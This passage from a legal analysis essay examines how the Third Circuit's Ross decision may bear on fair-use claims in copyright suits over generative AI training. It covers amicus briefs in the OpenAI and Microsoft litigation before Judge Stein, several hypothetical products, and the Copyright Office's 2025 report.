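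The brief's evidence on licensing is much stronger than anything in the *Ross* record, where Thomson Reuters had refused to sell. The evidence includes OpenAI's own 2023 deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and a 2025 agreement between Amazon and the New York Times. If a judge accepts that a market for training licenses exists, a developer that copied without paying has deprived the copyright owner of a fee that others pay. However, Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training, so publishers need Stein to disagree with them.

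Since Bibas's ruling, defence lawyers have emphasized how generative AI differs from Ross's product. Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025) predicted that the analysis for generative AI would probably "play out very differently", and that defendants could fare better on the question of the use's purpose. The law firm Patterson Belknap likewise expected them to stress that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. A general-purpose model answers questions about cooking and corrects computer code, and its developer didn't build it to replace any one publisher whose work it was trained on.

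Matthew Sag, who had criticized Bibas's ruling in 2025, filed a brief supporting neither side, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argued that technical copying that never communicates the author's expression to a new audience is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. He presented *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as applications of a rule that courts have followed for two decades. He also argued that licensing deals made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit don't prove a wider market, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet.

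Sag also cites *Ross* when he discusses whether lawful access to a work should matter under the fourth fair use factor. The Alliance cites the case deliberately, and its reading poses a greater risk to OpenAI because it could affect training on books a company had bought.

The Alliance argued in its brief that earlier fair use cases may be instructive but don't dictate the outcome of later ones, even when the technology is similar. It was responding to OpenAI's reliance on the Google book search case, but the same principle applies to *Ross*, so publishers can't treat it as settling every case about training.

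The defendants therefore have the better argument about purpose if their model is truly general. The panel's remark that ease doesn't justify copying is more dangerous for them, because nobody has settled how it applies to a model that learns from millions of works. Ross had a free source for the same points of law, but a developer that wants its model to write modern dialogue has no free source of it near the scale it needs. Books published in the United States before 1931 are out of copyright, but a model trained only on those would write in an outdated style.

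An author could answer that the developer didn't need her particular book, which is almost always true because removing one novel from the training data would make no noticeable difference. If judges require the developer to show that it needed each work, it will nearly always fail. It may well succeed if it only has to show that it needed modern books in general, unless it could have licensed enough of them.

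The older cases don't help much in deciding whether a developer must have needed each work it copied or only the collection as a whole, because Accolade and Google each needed the particular works they copied. The panel treated each headnote as a complete work, which favours judging need one work at a time, but Ross needed no headnotes at all. Judging need across the whole collection seems fairer for a general model, because otherwise a developer would be worse off for having drawn only a little from each author.

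### Two products under the same test

A company might buy 10,000 recent novels and scan them to train a general chatbot, which people use to plan holidays, summarize reports and occasionally write a story. A Delaware judge following *Ross* would ask what the chatbot is for, and would probably find its purpose quite different from a novel's. The company would do worse than Ross on the second factor, because fiction gets stronger protection than headnotes. It would also have copied every book in full, but the panel judged the amount by what the defendant needed for its purpose, so a judge who accepted the company's purpose might accept the amount as well.

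The effect on the market would probably decide the case. The chatbot does not replace a particular novel the way Ross hoped to replace Westlaw, so the authors would have to prove market dilution or a lost market for licences. Without good evidence of either, the judge could find fair use and still follow *Ross*.

The maker's position would be much worse if it trained the model on romance novels, sold a service that produced romances on request and advertised it as cheaper than buying books. It would then look much like Ross, even though the technology had not changed.

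A start-up might train a legal assistant on Westlaw's headnotes. When a lawyer asks about a tenant's deposit, the assistant writes a paragraph in its own words and cites opinions. Being generative AI hardly helps the start-up's case, because its customers want the same thing as Westlaw's and it could have trained on the opinions themselves. A judge in the Third Circuit would have great difficulty calling this fair use. Alsup might well agree, since he accepted Bibas's view of Ross's search tool while approving the training of Claude.

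A generative AI developer could face greater legal risk than Ross did. Ross showed users only text from judicial opinions, but an assistant trained to summarize law might write a sentence very close to a headnote. Thomson Reuters could then sue over the output as well as the training.

The hardest case, between these two, is a company that trains one general model on a vast collection that includes some headnotes, then sells it both as a chatbot and as a research tool for law firms. Under *Warhol*, the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, but this company copied the headnotes once, for both products. The panel didn't need to address this because Ross sold only one product. A judge could hold the company liable only for the legal product, but it would be hard to say what the company should pay for, since removing headnotes from a trained model is harder than deleting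 files.

### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next big test is Stein's case, which combines about a dozen suits by news organizations, other publishers and authors, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. In September both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted the 56 outside briefs, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Anna Kang counts 29 briefs supporting the copyright owners, 19 supporting the companies and eight supporting neither.

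Microsoft argues that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. News organizations replied that OpenAI and Microsoft imagine a world where they can freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Both sides in the authors' case had filed their last briefs by 24 November. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) says that Judge Stein will schedule a hearing and then rule based on facts the parties have agreed on.

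The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Minimum statutory damages would total $8.1 billion if they won on every work and Stein counted each one separately.

Rijo also describes a brief supporting neither side from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. *Ross* fits that distinction well. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in Congress today wants what a newspaper's reader wants, and may not visit the newspaper afterwards. Publishers would do better to cite the ruling against those answers than against the original training, because the model's many other uses weaken the argument against training. The comparison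 isn't perfect, because anyone may repeat the facts in a news report, and a chatbot that reports them in its own words may copy nothing protected.

No other appeals court has ruled on AI training, so Judge Stein can't simply follow the majority of appeals courts. He can accept that the *Ross* decision was correct about Ross Intelligence and still find for OpenAI.

### The Copyright Office's report

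Before any of these generative AI rulings, the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its report on generative AI training, on 9 May 2025. It concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the circumstances. In its view, training for non-commercial research is likely to be fair if the model can't reproduce the works, while copying from pirate sources to generate competing content is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available.

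Most commercial chatbots fall between those points, but the Office was tougher on them than Alsup was. It wrote that using vast amounts of copyrighted work to make competing expressive content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially where the developer got the work illegally. It accepted market dilution as a form of harm six weeks before Chhabria did. It also rejected the argument that training is transformative because it resembles human learning, which underlies the Justice Department's comparison with the young Joan Didion.

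The Copyright Office's report does not bind judges, who decide what is fair use and can give the Office's reasoning as much weight as they think it deserves. The report's political standing came into doubt the day after its release, when the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged her dismissal in court. Since September 2026, the Justice Department has taken a position much closer to OpenAI's. Publishers can still cite the report against the department's position, and Judge Stein can disagree with both.
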